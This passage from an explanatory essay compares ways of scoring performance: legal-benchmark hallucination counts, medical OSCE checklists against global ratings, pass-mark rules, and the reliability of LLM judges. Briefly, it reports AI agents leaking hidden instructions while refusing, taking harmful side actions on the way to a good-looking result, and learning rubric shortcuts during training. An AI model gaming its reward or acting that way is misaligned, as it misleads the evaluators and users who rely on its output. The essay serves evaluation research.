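In that version, a separate check compares the work with the source documents to find hallucinations. A hallucination counts as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor hallucinations are errors that are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, and they don't set the task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly influenced which work lawyers preferred.

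The leaderboard lists the criterion pass rate, the number of material hallucinations per task and the task pass rate side by side. These are six of its top fifteen entries as of early December:

| Rank | Model and setting | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
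| 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra (high) | 92.5% | 0.03 | 13.3% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder Full (max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| 7 | Muse Wonder (max) | 95.1% | 0.89 | 10.0% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Among the top fifteen entries, Muse Spark 1.3 meets the most criteria but also has the largest number of material hallucinations. If these hallucinations were spread randomly over the tasks, about 81% of its outputs would contain at least one, compared with about 3% for GPT-6.2 Astra at the high setting.

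Ranking these entries by criteria met would put the one with the most misleading claims first, a real example of the problem raised earlier with using weighted scores as rankings. The rubrics have no criterion for most invented claims, so the choice of weights isn't the cause.

The same check may explain why GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second here, ahead of Wonder Full, but came twelfth in the Vals AI run, behind Wonder Full. The harness, judges and settings also differ, so the check probably isn't the only reason.

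The three entries with the highest criterion pass rates average 1.06 material hallucinations per task, and the other twelve average 0.23. This isn't enough to conclude that models that meet more criteria generally hallucinate more. All three are Meta models and may share the same weakness. Including only the top fifteen entries also exaggerates the pattern, because a model that hallucinates often can make the list only if it does very well on the criteria, and models that do badly on both don't appear.

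Artificial Analysis also reports a "near-pass" rate, which accepts work that misses up to one or two criteria but still gives zero for a material hallucination. This is close to the narrow gate that defenders of gates should want. But the rubric doesn't mark which criteria are essential, so work could miss an essential one and still count as a near-pass.

If only the criterion pass rate were published, a lawyer choosing between Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the high setting would see Muse Spark ahead by 3.5 percentage points. But over a hundred similar tasks, Muse Spark would make about 168 claims that could mislead a reader on a substantive point, compared with about three for Astra.

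## What examinations of people show about the three methods

People can also complete nearly every item on a checklist and still make a mistake that could injure someone. Studies of medical examinations show how often this happens.

### Two ways to score one performance

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates rotate through short stations and perform a practical task at each, such as examining an actor who plays a patient or carrying out a procedure on a mannequin. According to *Measuring the Effect of Using a Borderline Students’ Characteristics Model on Reliability*, Harden introduced the format in 1975, with 18 stations and two rest stations.

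With a checklist, the examiner marks each step of one task as done or not done. The score is usually the share of steps done, which is a weighted score with equal weights. Besides the overall grade, many global rating scales include grades for a few broad qualities, such as how well the candidate handles the instruments.

Some schools use the overall grades to set the checklist's pass mark, a method called borderline regression. For each station, they fit a line that predicts checklist scores from global grades, with intercept $a$ and slope $b$. If $g_0$ is the grade that means "borderline", then

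$$\text{pass mark} = a + b\,g_0$$

The examiners' overall judgments set the pass mark, which was 72 at one station described in *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*. Each candidate still passes or fails on points, so a candidate with 75 passes that station even if the examiner thought the performance was unsafe.

### Dangerous performances with high scores

In *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists for the assessment*, Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011) filmed 34 first-year residents as they inserted a catheter into a large neck vein on a simulator. Two trained evaluators scored each video with a ten-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale. In the overall rating, they judged 21 residents competent and 13 not competent. Eleven of those 13 had scored at least 80% on the checklists.

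All eleven had made serious errors. Five broke sterile technique. Four lost control of the guidewire, the thin wire that leads the catheter into the vein, for a median of 35 seconds. A loose wire can travel into the bloodstream. The other two needed more than six attempts to reach the vein, and complications become much more common after three.

"Never let go of the guidewire" is one of 21 items on the longer checklist, so a resident who fails only that item scores 95.2%. A gate on that item and on "Maintain sterile technique" could have caught nine of the eleven residents, provided the evaluators also marked those items as failed. It would have missed the other two, who made repeated attempts, because neither checklist has an item for the number of attempts.

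Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem either. These are the results for the 21-item checklist at three pass marks:

| Pass mark | Competent residents who pass | Incompetent residents who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 of 21 | 10 of 13 |
| 90% | 16 of 21 | 6 of 13 |
| 100% | 2 of 21 | 0 of 13 |

There are eleven incompetent residents in the paper's text, but its figures for the 80% cut-off imply ten. All-pass scoring, shown in the last row, fails every incompetent resident and also 19 of the 21 competent ones.

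Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of competence, so they treated the global rating as correct and tested the checklists against it. Someone could equally treat the checklists as correct. The evaluators also agreed only moderately on who was competent (kappa = 0.52). But the case against the checklists doesn't depend entirely on the rating, since the evaluators recorded specific errors that could harm a patient.

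Other checklists have similar gaps. *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization*, a systematic review, found that infection control made up an average of 11% of the items on checklists for simulators, compared with 60% on checklists for real patients.

A larger study, which shares two researchers with the first, found the same problem with pass marks. Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures*, compared the two instruments on 218 filmed performances by 47 residents. They set the checklists' pass marks with standard methods, but too many performances that the raters considered incompetent still passed. The raters' most common reason for judging a performance incompetent was a clinically significant error.

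Yet the checklists ranked the performances well. Depending on the procedure, a randomly chosen competent performance scored higher than a randomly chosen incompetent one about 84% to 93% of the time. This supports the defense of weighted scores for ranking, but also shows that a good ranking doesn't guarantee a safe pass mark.

Residents can complete every item on a checklist and still fall short on a global rating. In *Mind the Gap*, Meliagros, Garber and colleagues studied residents on a hospital's procedure service. For one procedure, 94% of residents completed every item, but only 79% did so and also earned a global rating of at least 4. For the other, the figures were 79% and 48%. So about 16% of the residents with perfect checklists were rated below 4 on the first procedure, and about 39% on the second. A rating below 4 doesn't necessarily mean that a performance was dangerous, but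 all-pass scoring would have given every resident with a perfect checklist the same result.

### Thoroughness and expertise

Checklists can also fail to distinguish experts from beginners. Ma and colleagues cite 1999 work by Hodges and colleagues, who found that OSCE checklists, unlike global ratings, were poor at detecting increasing expertise. One explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness, so an expert may lose points for skipping questions that won't change the diagnosis, while a beginner goes through every step.

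*Validation of the imperial college surgical assessment device for spinal anesthesia* (Corvetto, Fuentes and colleagues, 2017) tested ten first-year residents who had never performed spinal anesthesia, ten third-year residents and ten specialists. Everyone watched a video on the technique, then worked on a simulator.

| Median result | First-year residents | Third-year residents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
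| Checklist (0 to 16) | 12 | 12.5 | 12 |
| Global rating scale (7 to 35) | 13 | 23.5 | 34.75 |
| Attempts to place the needle | 14.5 | 5 | 1 |

The first-year residents matched the specialists on the checklist even though they typically needed more than fourteen attempts to place the needle. Corvetto and colleagues suggest that the video had taught them most of the steps on the list. If so, the checklist measured their knowledge of the procedure rather than their ability to perform it, which the global rating measured.

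*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of scoring 144 Dutch residents after a two-week emergency course. Each resident treated one simulated patient. An examiner checked off 8 to 11 critical decisions, such as recognizing a blocked airway, and also rated the whole performance from 1 to 10. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.19).

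The researchers also had eight raters score videos of 22 of the residents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.30 on whether the decisions were correct, 0.39 on whether they were timely, and 0.50 on the global rating. A reliable result would require 13 raters for correctness but only four for the global rating. Discussions afterwards showed that the raters, who came from different medical specialties, disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. That is also a problem for gates, because a gate would use a list of critical decisions.

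Still, these figures probably make the checklist look worse than it is. Residents averaged 92% to 96% on three of the four cases, so their scores could barely distinguish them. On the fourth, a patient in shock from blood loss, they averaged 40%, although their global ratings were no lower than on the other cases. Much of the variation in checklist scores therefore came from which case a resident got. The agreement figures come from two of the easy cases, and this type of statistic is low when candidates barely differ, even if raters disagree only a little.

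### Evidence in the checklist's favor

Checklists and global ratings agree much better across many studies. A 2015 systematic review of 45 simulation studies that used both found a pooled correlation of 0.76 between them. Raters agreed about equally well on both, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next, at 0.80 compared with 0.69. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) cites this review as evidence that checklists are better than their reputation. It also cites a later study of internal medicine residents in which checklists detected expertise as well as rating scales did. Only one of that study's 27 stations showed ratings rising with training while checklist scores didn't.

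But a high correlation can hide the failures that matter most, because it reflects all the candidates and not just the few who score well but make a mistake that endangers patients. In the catheter study, the 21-item checklist correlated with the overall rating at 0.60, or 0.79 after a correction for rater error. That is close to the review's average, yet the checklist passed most of the incompetent residents.

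*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) reports some of the best results for a checklist. Forty-five doctors at three levels of experience made ultrasound images of the same healthy man's heart, and an expert graded the images without knowing who had made them. The checklist score's correlation with experience was 0.74, almost the same as the global rating's 0.76. When a second expert graded ten of the examinations, the two experts' agreement was 0.95 on the checklist total but only 0.61 on the global rating.

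With this checklist, the expert graded several features of each image from 1 to 5 and gave missing images zero, for a maximum of 440 points. The score therefore depends on dozens of small quality judgments as well as on whether each step was done, so the checklist combines the two methods. When the researchers used average grades instead of totals, the experts' agreement fell to 0.66, not much higher than for the global rating. The experts also judged finished images of a healthy patient, so nobody could lose control of a wire or miss a disease.

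### One total or several hurdles

Examiners must also decide how to combine results from the parts of an examination. Under a compensatory rule, they add up the parts and apply one pass mark to the total. Under a conjunctive rule, candidates must pass each part separately, which makes every part a gate. Licensing examiners who use critical steps apply the conjunctive rule to single actions.

Separate hurdles are less forgiving of bad luck because each one depends on fewer observations. Suppose an examination has four parts with ten tasks each, and the standard is 60%. A candidate who can do 75% of the tasks in every part is competent. If chance affects each task independently, the candidate scores below 60% on a given part about 7.8% of the time. The probability of passing all four is

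$$(1 - 0.078)^4 \approx 0.72$$

The compensatory rule, with a single pass mark of 24 out of 40, fails 1.2% of candidates like this one, while the conjunctive rule fails more than a quarter.

Another candidate can do 90% of the tasks in three parts but only 30% in the fourth, which is also 75% overall:

| Candidate | Passes on the total | Passes all four parts |
|---|---|---|
| 75% ability in every part | 98.8% | 72% |
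| 90% in three parts, 30% in one | Over 99% | 4.7% |

Only the conjunctive rule catches the second candidate's weakness. If that weakness is in emergency care, an examiner may accept some unfair failures to catch it. Giving that part more tasks would reduce the unfair failures, and so would requiring a separate pass only in the parts where a weakness is dangerous.

*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) estimates these errors for 147 medical students at Heidelberg, who had to pass two written tests and an OSCE. Each test had a reliability above 0.75, which is usually considered good. Yet if the students had taken a second, equivalent set of tests, the agreement between the two overall pass/fail decisions would have been only 0.47, measured by kappa.

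According to their model, 2.3% of the students were below the required standard, and the three hurdles failed about 83% of them, along with 3.5% of the competent students. Because there were far more competent students, only 36% of those who failed were below the standard.

Each test by itself had an even lower kappa, between 0.33 and 0.41, so the conjunctive rule isn't the only reason for the low kappa. When very few students are below the standard, most of them are only just below it, so a small error changes the decision. Resits make the hurdles much weaker. Students could retake each test twice, and if they learned nothing between attempts, the rule would stop only 47% of those below the standard after the resits.

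The level of each pass mark can matter as much as the rule. UCLA's medical school requires students to pass an eight-station OSCE with separate pass marks for history taking, physical examination and interaction with patients, as well as an overall pass mark. Lee, Hernandez and colleagues (2018) report in *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* that 5% of students in 2015 missed the overall mark, but 29% failed because they missed at least one of the four. Most of those who failed missed the mark for physical examination.

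For the 2016 examination, six clinicians set new pass marks by estimating how many barely competent students would complete each item. They lowered the physical examination pass mark from 58% to 48%. The failure rate was 5%, even though the rule was still conjunctive. Nobody missed the new overall pass mark, so every student who failed did so on at least one of the separate hurdles.

The study has a rare outside check, because 170 of the 2016 students also took the national clinical skills examination. Of the seven who failed it, one had failed under the school's new marks, and two would have failed under the old ones. Of the 163 who passed it, six had failed under the new marks, and 26 would have failed under the old ones. Using the old marks would therefore have failed one more student who went on to fail the national examination, but also 20 more who went on to pass it. Neither set of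 marks was good at identifying students who would fail the national examination.

Dental examination results are also sensitive to how the pass mark is set. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* (Ho, O'Malley and Vahid Roudsari, 2025) cites a final examination where raising the pass mark from 50% to 54.6% cut the pass rate from 100% to 80%. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of dental OSCEs, found that few studies had tested how schools make pass/fail decisions, although different methods led to materially different results.

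Changing the weights has less effect overall. Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year OSCE with simpler item weights, and the decision changed for eight candidates, or 3%. They estimated that these eight made up about 30% of the borderline group. The decision was only whether a candidate had to take 12 more stations. This design suits uncertain decisions because examiners can spend the extra time on the candidates they are least sure about.

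Failing a hurdle can reflect poor performance rather than bad luck. To pass a case at Michigan State University, students had to show minimum competence in communication, history taking and physical examination, and they had to pass at least four of six cases. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* (Mavis, Wagner and colleagues, 2013) reports that 41 of 97 students missed this standard in a year when the result didn't yet count. The actors who played the patients gave the original scores. When pairs of faculty members reviewed 82 of the failed encounters, both rated the performance unsatisfactory in 74% of them, and at least one did in 93%. Most of these failures were therefore real, although the faculty didn't review encounters that students had passed and so couldn't count the failures that the actors had missed.

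A conjunctive rule can also be too weak to change who passes. Toale, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, tested 13 surgical trainees at eight stations. Only one trainee passed all eight stations, but nine passed under a compensatory rule, and the same nine passed when the rule also required them to pass at least half the stations.

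The second rule didn't require a pass at any particular station. Only four trainees passed the emergency laparotomy, an operation on a patient with an injured liver. Nine passed the whole examination, so at least five of them failed the laparotomy. The matching pass rates therefore don't show that compensatory and conjunctive rules are interchangeable. If the examiners had made the laparotomy a gate, at most four trainees could have passed.

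Requiring trainees to pass all eight stations would have been too harsh for a test of this length, because a competent surgeon with a 90% chance of passing each station would pass all eight only 43% of the time. Toale and colleagues estimate that six stations are enough to rank trainees reliably, but 14 are needed to decide reliably whether a trainee has reached the standard.

### From candidates to models

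No competent resident in the catheter study scored below 80% on either checklist. A low score was therefore stronger evidence of weak work than a high score was of good work. The same was true of failing and passing the automated tests in METR's software study.

An examiner watching someone insert a catheter can see the guidewire slip for half a minute, even though the slip may leave no trace once the catheter is in place. An LLM judge usually reads only the finished text. This matters less for written advice, where the text is what the patient receives. For most written answers, the heart ultrasound study is a closer comparison than the catheter study because the expert graded a finished product. But an AI agent can delete a file or use the wrong account on the way to a good-looking result, and a judge needs a record of the agent's actions to notice.

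What the judge can see also affects the score. Dankbaar and colleagues found that residents averaged 93% on the checklist when raters watched live and 82% when raters watched on video. The video raters couldn't ask questions or move to get a better view, but they may have been more objective because they weren't in the room.

Time limits make human checklist scores harder to inflate. In a 15-minute station, a candidate who asks an unnecessary question has less time to treat the patient. A language model can easily add another paragraph, so it can collect minor points without losing important ones. If thoroughness is a poor sign of expertise in doctors, it is probably an even poorer one in models.

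Models can also learn from the checklist itself. According to Mavis and colleagues, schools often keep checklist items secret even from students who fail, so they can reuse the cases. The beginners in the anesthesia study matched the specialists' checklist scores after seeing one video. A developer can use a rubric as the reward throughout training, which gives a model far more practice at meeting the rubric's criteria than those beginners had.

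The results for global ratings depend on the rater. In most of these studies, the raters were doctors who knew the procedure, and some had hours of training with the scale. Two such raters may be enough, since *Picking the Right Tool for the Job* (Lord, Zuege and colleagues, 2019) found that global scales for catheter insertion stayed dependable with two. Mavis and colleagues cite evidence that trained physicians give more accurate global ratings than people without medical training. With checklists, however, the actors at Michigan State found failures that the faculty mostly confirmed. An LLM judge with little knowledge of a field may be more like those actors than like a specialist, so good results from expert examiners don't show that its overall verdicts are reliable.

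The arithmetic of hurdles applies to models too, but evaluators can test a model much more often than a person. A model that omits the ambulance in 5% of emergencies has a 66% chance of getting through eight test questions without an omission. With two hundred questions, it would almost certainly omit the ambulance at least once, and the evaluator could estimate how often it does. But more questions won't fix a judge who consistently misreads the criterion. Extra attempts at the same question create the same problem as resits. If an evaluator counts the best of three answers, a model can pass an emergency question that it failed twice, while a real user may see only a failed answer.

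## Whether the essential criterion can be named in advance and judged reliably

A gate works only if the rubric writer names the right criterion in advance and the judge applies it correctly. The gate won't stop answer A if the writer doesn't think to require advice to call an ambulance, or if the judge mistakes "get him seen soon" for that advice.

### Finding the few criteria that matter

Experts are expensive, so some developers have a language model write the rubric. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested how much of an expert's rubric a model can recover. They used 20 document review tasks from Harvey's benchmark, 16 to develop their method and four to test it. Experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for each of the four test tasks. They gave the model the instructions and documents but not the experts' rubric. The model searched for criteria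 in several ways, such as going through contracts one provision at a time or following one company across all the files, and produced 336 to 478 candidates per task.

These candidates covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. But nobody wants a rubric with 400 criteria, so the researchers ranked the candidates and kept the top 60, about as many as the experts had written. Those covered only 34.9%. For comparison, the researchers also made a selection with the experts' rubric in view:

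| Candidates kept | Covered by the ranking | Covered when selecting with the experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Most of what the short list missed was therefore among the candidates, but too far down the ranking.

The ranking had no measure of importance, though. Each candidate $c$ got the average similarity in meaning between it and the five candidates closest to it, $N(c)$:

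$$s(c) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c' \in N(c)} \text{similarity}(c, c')$$

The similarity ranking put requirements that the model had generated many times in slightly different words at the top, while a rare but decisive one could rank low. This result shows that repetition is a poor guide to what belongs in a rubric, but not that models can't recognize what matters. Two methods that had a language model prune the list did worse than the similarity ranking, but they also tried to recover the experts' whole list, and Harvey's rubrics don't mark which criteria are essential. The study is also small, and a language model decided which criteria matched, with no human check.

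About one in eight of the experts' criteria never appeared among the candidates. On one of the development tasks, which the researchers graded more strictly, a fifth of the misses required knowledge that wasn't in the documents. The traps in Maloo's benchmark often require such knowledge, because experienced practitioners recognize them from similar cases they have seen. Generating more candidates in the same way added at most 1.5 percentage points of coverage, while each new way of searching added 6 to 10. Someone worried about missing the essential criterion should therefore try a different way of searching before asking for a longer list.

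Asking models directly which criteria are essential has a different weakness, because models say yes too often. In Aich and colleagues' simulated expert panel, the criteria voted essential held more than four-fifths of the weight. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion got the same number of votes, so the panel couldn't separate the essential ones from the rest. Requiring a response to pass every criterion such a panel endorses would be close to all-pass scoring.

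In RESEARCHRUBRICS, people decided which criteria were mandatory, which Sharma and colleagues define as "required for a minimally viable response". One person wrote the question and its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result independently. The writers had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose fields they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in each topic.

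The mandatory label comes directly from the weight, so raising a criterion from 3 points to 4 makes it mandatory. The extra point barely changes a weighted score based on about 26 criteria, but with a gate it would determine whether an answer that fails the criterion gets any credit. A rubric writer who plans to use gates should decide separately from the weight whether failing a criterion makes the answer unusable.

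### Faults that a gate makes worse

A well-chosen criterion can still be badly written. Aich and colleagues sorted the possible faults into a taxonomy called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy), which they developed from 255 expert annotations on 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. They worked in four rounds and stopped when new rubrics no longer revealed new kinds of fault. The taxonomy has nine, and they affect a gate in different ways:

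| Fault | Meaning | Effect on a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words like "appropriate" with no explanation | The result depends on the judge |
| Ungrounded verification | A fact to check, but no reference to check it against | The judge has to guess |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion | A minor omission can fail the whole answer |
| Missing criteria | Nothing covers a requirement of the task | There is no gate |
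| Rigid | Stricter than the task requires | Good answers fail |
| Redundant | Two criteria test the same thing | The judge has two chances to fail a good answer wrongly |
| Hackable | A surface feature stands in for the substance | Bad answers pass |
| Misaligned | The criterion tests the wrong thing | Good answers fail or bad ones pass |
| Miscalibrated weighting | The points don't match the importance | None, because a gate ignores points |

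A gate fixes only the last of these faults. It doesn't help when a criterion is missing, and it makes the other seven faults more harmful because a single verdict can now decide the whole score.

Models aren't yet reliable at finding these faults by reading the rubric. Aich and colleagues introduced eight of them into 60 expert-written rubrics, one at a time, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each version or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time. It missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification and declared only 18% of the original rubrics free of faults. Some of the faults it reported in the originals may have been real, since the researchers had found badly ordered weights in those same rubrics. A simple classifier that used 17 measurements of each rubric identified the fault in 75.0% of cases, but it compared the damaged rubric with the original, which a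 rubric writer doesn't have.

### Seventeen criteria that nobody could meet

Harvey's private test set used all-pass scoring, which requires a response to meet every criterion to pass a task. Each of the 17 unsolvable criteria that Harvey later removed from the 120 tasks had therefore made its task impossible to pass. Vals AI reports that Harvey also replaced a source document that didn't match its task.

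If the private tasks have about 60 criteria each, like the public ones, the set has about 7,200 criteria, and the 17 were 0.24% of them. If each of the 17 was in a different task, 14.2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, and a perfect agent could have scored at most 85.8%. The loss would have been smaller if several were in the same task. With equal weights and partial credit, the 17 criteria would have lowered a perfect agent's score by about a quarter of a percentage point.

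The pass rates alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because when the best model finishes only 7% of tasks, as in May, an impossible task looks like a hard one. Results for individual criteria are more informative. If no model ever meets a criterion, someone should check whether it can be met. Huawei's training method has a stronger safeguard, described earlier, which tests every essential criterion on a trusted reference answer.

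Narrow gates also reduce the risk. If Harvey had made one criterion per task a gate and the 17 faulty ones were scattered at random, the chance that any of them was a gate would have been only about one in four. In practice the chance should be even lower, because people are likely to check a gate more carefully than the sixtieth item on a list.

### What a judge's mistake does

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, and these errors are independent. A perfect answer passes one gate 97% of the time. It passes sixty gates with probability

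$$0.97^{60} \approx 0.16$$

With nine gates, one for each legal issue in Harvey's sample task, the figure is 76%.

Harvey's judges probably wrongly fail less than 3% of criteria. They fail the best model on less than 4% of its criteria in total, so at a 3% error rate, about four-fifths of those failures would be the judges' mistakes. The model also finished more than 16% of its tasks, which suggests a lower error rate, although uneven rubric lengths could also explain that.

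The opposite mistake removes the protection completely. If the judge wrongly decides that answer A advises calling an ambulance, the answer passes the gate and also gets the 10 points for that advice, which brings its score to 100%.

Both kinds of error distort the results when failures are rare. Suppose a model omits the advice to call an ambulance in 1% of emergencies, and the judge wrongly fails 3% of good answers and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 omit the advice, and the judge catches 90 of them. It also fails 297 of the 9,900 good answers, so the gate reports 387 failures, of which 77% are false alarms. For a second model that omits the advice twice as often, the gate reports 474 failures, so the reported rate rises only from 3.9% to 4.7% when the true rate doubles.

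### How often judges are wrong

Peng, Qi and colleagues measured these errors directly in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing one criterion with either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work. Two groups of people labeled every item independently, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

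They scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the judge passes a criterion that is met, and how often it fails one that isn't. If $\alpha$ is the share of met criteria that the judge wrongly fails and $\beta$ the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly passes, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

| Material | Best judge | Balanced accuracy | People, on average |
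|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding records | GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

The best judges were thus about as accurate as trained people, even though the people had an advantage because their own labels were the starting point for the correct answers. Newer models may do better. But if the coding judge's errors are evenly split, it wrongly fails 10.6% of met criteria and wrongly passes 10.6% of unmet ones. At that rate, a perfect piece of work would pass one gate 89% of the time and all of sixty gates about once in 800 attempts. The researchers had also removed ambiguous criteria and ones that combined several conditions, so judges may make more mistakes on rubrics that still contain them.

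Judges made some mistakes by accepting partial evidence and others by adding requirements. In one case, based on a real item, a criterion required the agent not to reveal its hidden instructions. The agent refused to hand over a secret key but quoted the hidden rule while refusing. The judge noticed the refusal and passed it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, wrongly required an answer to call a software filter a necessary precaution, and failed it even though it described the right filter.

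A judge's strictness depends on what it is judging, so an evaluator who most fears passing work that should fail cannot assume that a judge strict on one kind of material will be strict on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and lenient on research reports, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse.

None of these figures is specific to essential criteria. Sharma and colleagues come closest, finding that judges and people disagreed less on mandatory criteria than on optional ones, which would support using gates. But they give no figure in the text and mention adjusting for group size only when comparing other types of criteria. Part of the difference could therefore come from having fewer mandatory criteria to disagree about.

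How often judges agree depends on the type of criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges and found that the judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth of coverage. A gate on whether the memo mentions the change-of-control clause will be more consistent than a gate on whether it analyzes the clause properly, although a lawyer may care more about the analysis.

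### Better wording and separate calls

The easiest remedy is to put examples in the criterion. In RESEARCHRUBRICS, short examples raised agreement between judges and people by 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, while having a language model expand the wording lowered agreement by 19 to 22 points. Human experts should therefore keep control of a gate's wording. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five graded examples of student chemistry answers, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, but 32 of its 819 verdicts changed from right to wrong.

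Another option is to judge each criterion in a separate call, but the evidence on whether this helps seems to conflict. Peng and colleagues tested six models with several criteria in one call. On coding records, all six became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, and one lost 35.4 points. On research reports, the effect was much smaller, and accuracy sometimes improved.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared five grading methods on student essays, harmful requests and two sets of biology tasks, using expert grades as the standard. Giving the judge the whole rubric in one call usually worked best. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 9.8% of the scale with this method, and by 23.5% when a model first split the rubric into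 smaller criteria. Using a separate call for each item made all five models less accurate on a DNA-ordering task, but it helped some weaker models with biology questions, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%.

The two studies measured different things. Dev and colleagues checked whether the total was close to the experts' total, so errors on different criteria could cancel out. For example, a judge that wrongly credits the ambulance and wrongly denies two 5-point courtesies gets the gate wrong but still arrives at the correct total. Their splitting method also had a model write the smaller criteria, so a poor result may be due more to bad criteria than to judging each one separately. They didn't test any reasoning models.

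Peng and colleagues' result is more relevant to gates because they checked individual verdicts. An evaluator can judge each gate in a separate call and still grade the remaining criteria together, which adds little to the cost.

### Several judges

Rao and Callison-Burch's software can combine judges by majority, by requiring all of them to pass a criterion, or by accepting a pass from any one. The choice of rule determines which error becomes rarer. These are the results for judges who each wrongly fail 3% of good answers and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones, if their errors are independent:

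| Rule | Good answers that fail | Bad answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3% | 10% |
| Two judges, both must pass it | 5.9% | 1% |
| Two judges, one pass is enough | 0.09% | 19% |
| Majority of three | 0.26% | 2.8% |

Real judges share some of their errors. Among three leading models in RuVerBench, errors overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. This overlap is low enough for a mixed panel to help, but probably higher than chance, so the table is too optimistic.

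Asking the same judge several times helps less. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes. If the judge is right with probability $p$ each time, a majority of three is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Taking the majority of three independent votes raises a judge's accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, but lowers it from 40% to 35.2%. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On those, it was correct 10.5% of the time with one vote and never with nine. If the essential criterion is among them, repeated voting only makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

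Different judges make the same mistakes if they all receive the same incomplete material. Vals AI found that the software for reading Word files in Harvey's benchmark dropped tracked changes, so neither judge could see the text an agent had inserted or deleted, even though some criteria were about those edits. Fixing the software helped in a way that adding a third judge would not have.

When a judge returns "cannot assess", Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets evaluators skip the criterion or treat it as failed, among other options. Skipping is reasonable for an ordinary criterion, but skipping an essential one lets an unchecked answer through. Failing the answer automatically may reject a good one, so a person should review these cases.

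### Programs and people

Some gates can be checked without a language model. One criterion in RuVerBench required a coding agent to read a file before editing it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed an agent that hadn't. Another required output in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed output in English. A short program could check the order of the agent's actions or the writing system of the output, and would return the same result every time.

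Programs judge a requirement well only when it is formal. A search for the word "ambulance" is both hackable and rigid, in RIFT's terms, because it would pass an answer that says no ambulance is needed and fail one that says to dial the emergency number now.

Human review becomes more practical when it covers only the gates. Labeling RuVerBench took about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per criterion, which covered two independent labels and resolving disagreements. At that rate, checking one gate in each of Harvey's 120 private tasks would take about 24 hours per model, compared with more than 1,400 hours for all 7,200 or so criteria. Legal work may take longer per criterion, but the ratio between the two totals would be similar.

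The reviewers need to know the subject. In a small pilot by Dev and colleagues, three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the biology questions no more accurately than GPT-4.1 did. Trained reviewers also make mistakes. In RuVerBench, the two groups of reviewers disagreed on almost 10% of the criteria.

Reviewing only the answers that fail a gate takes even less work, but it misses failures that the judge passed. In the example with 10,000 emergencies, an expert who reviewed the 387 reported failures could clear the 297 false alarms but would never see the ten omissions that the judge had passed. Checking 500 randomly chosen passes would find at least one of the ten only about 40% of the time. It is better to pass an answer only if two different judges pass it, and to send the rest to an expert. The expert would then review 684 answers, and only one omission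 would get through instead of ten, provided that the judges' errors are independent and the expert makes none.

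## What models learn when they are trained on the score

A developer who uses a rubric to train a model, rather than only to evaluate finished answers, applies it thousands of times and adjusts the model after each batch. This gives the model many chances to learn shortcuts for earning points. In several experiments from 2026, models learned such shortcuts and their answers got worse.

### From verdicts to an update

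Most of these experiments train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This method compares each answer's reward, usually its weighted score, with the average for a group of 8 or 16 answers to the same question, and the model learns from the difference.

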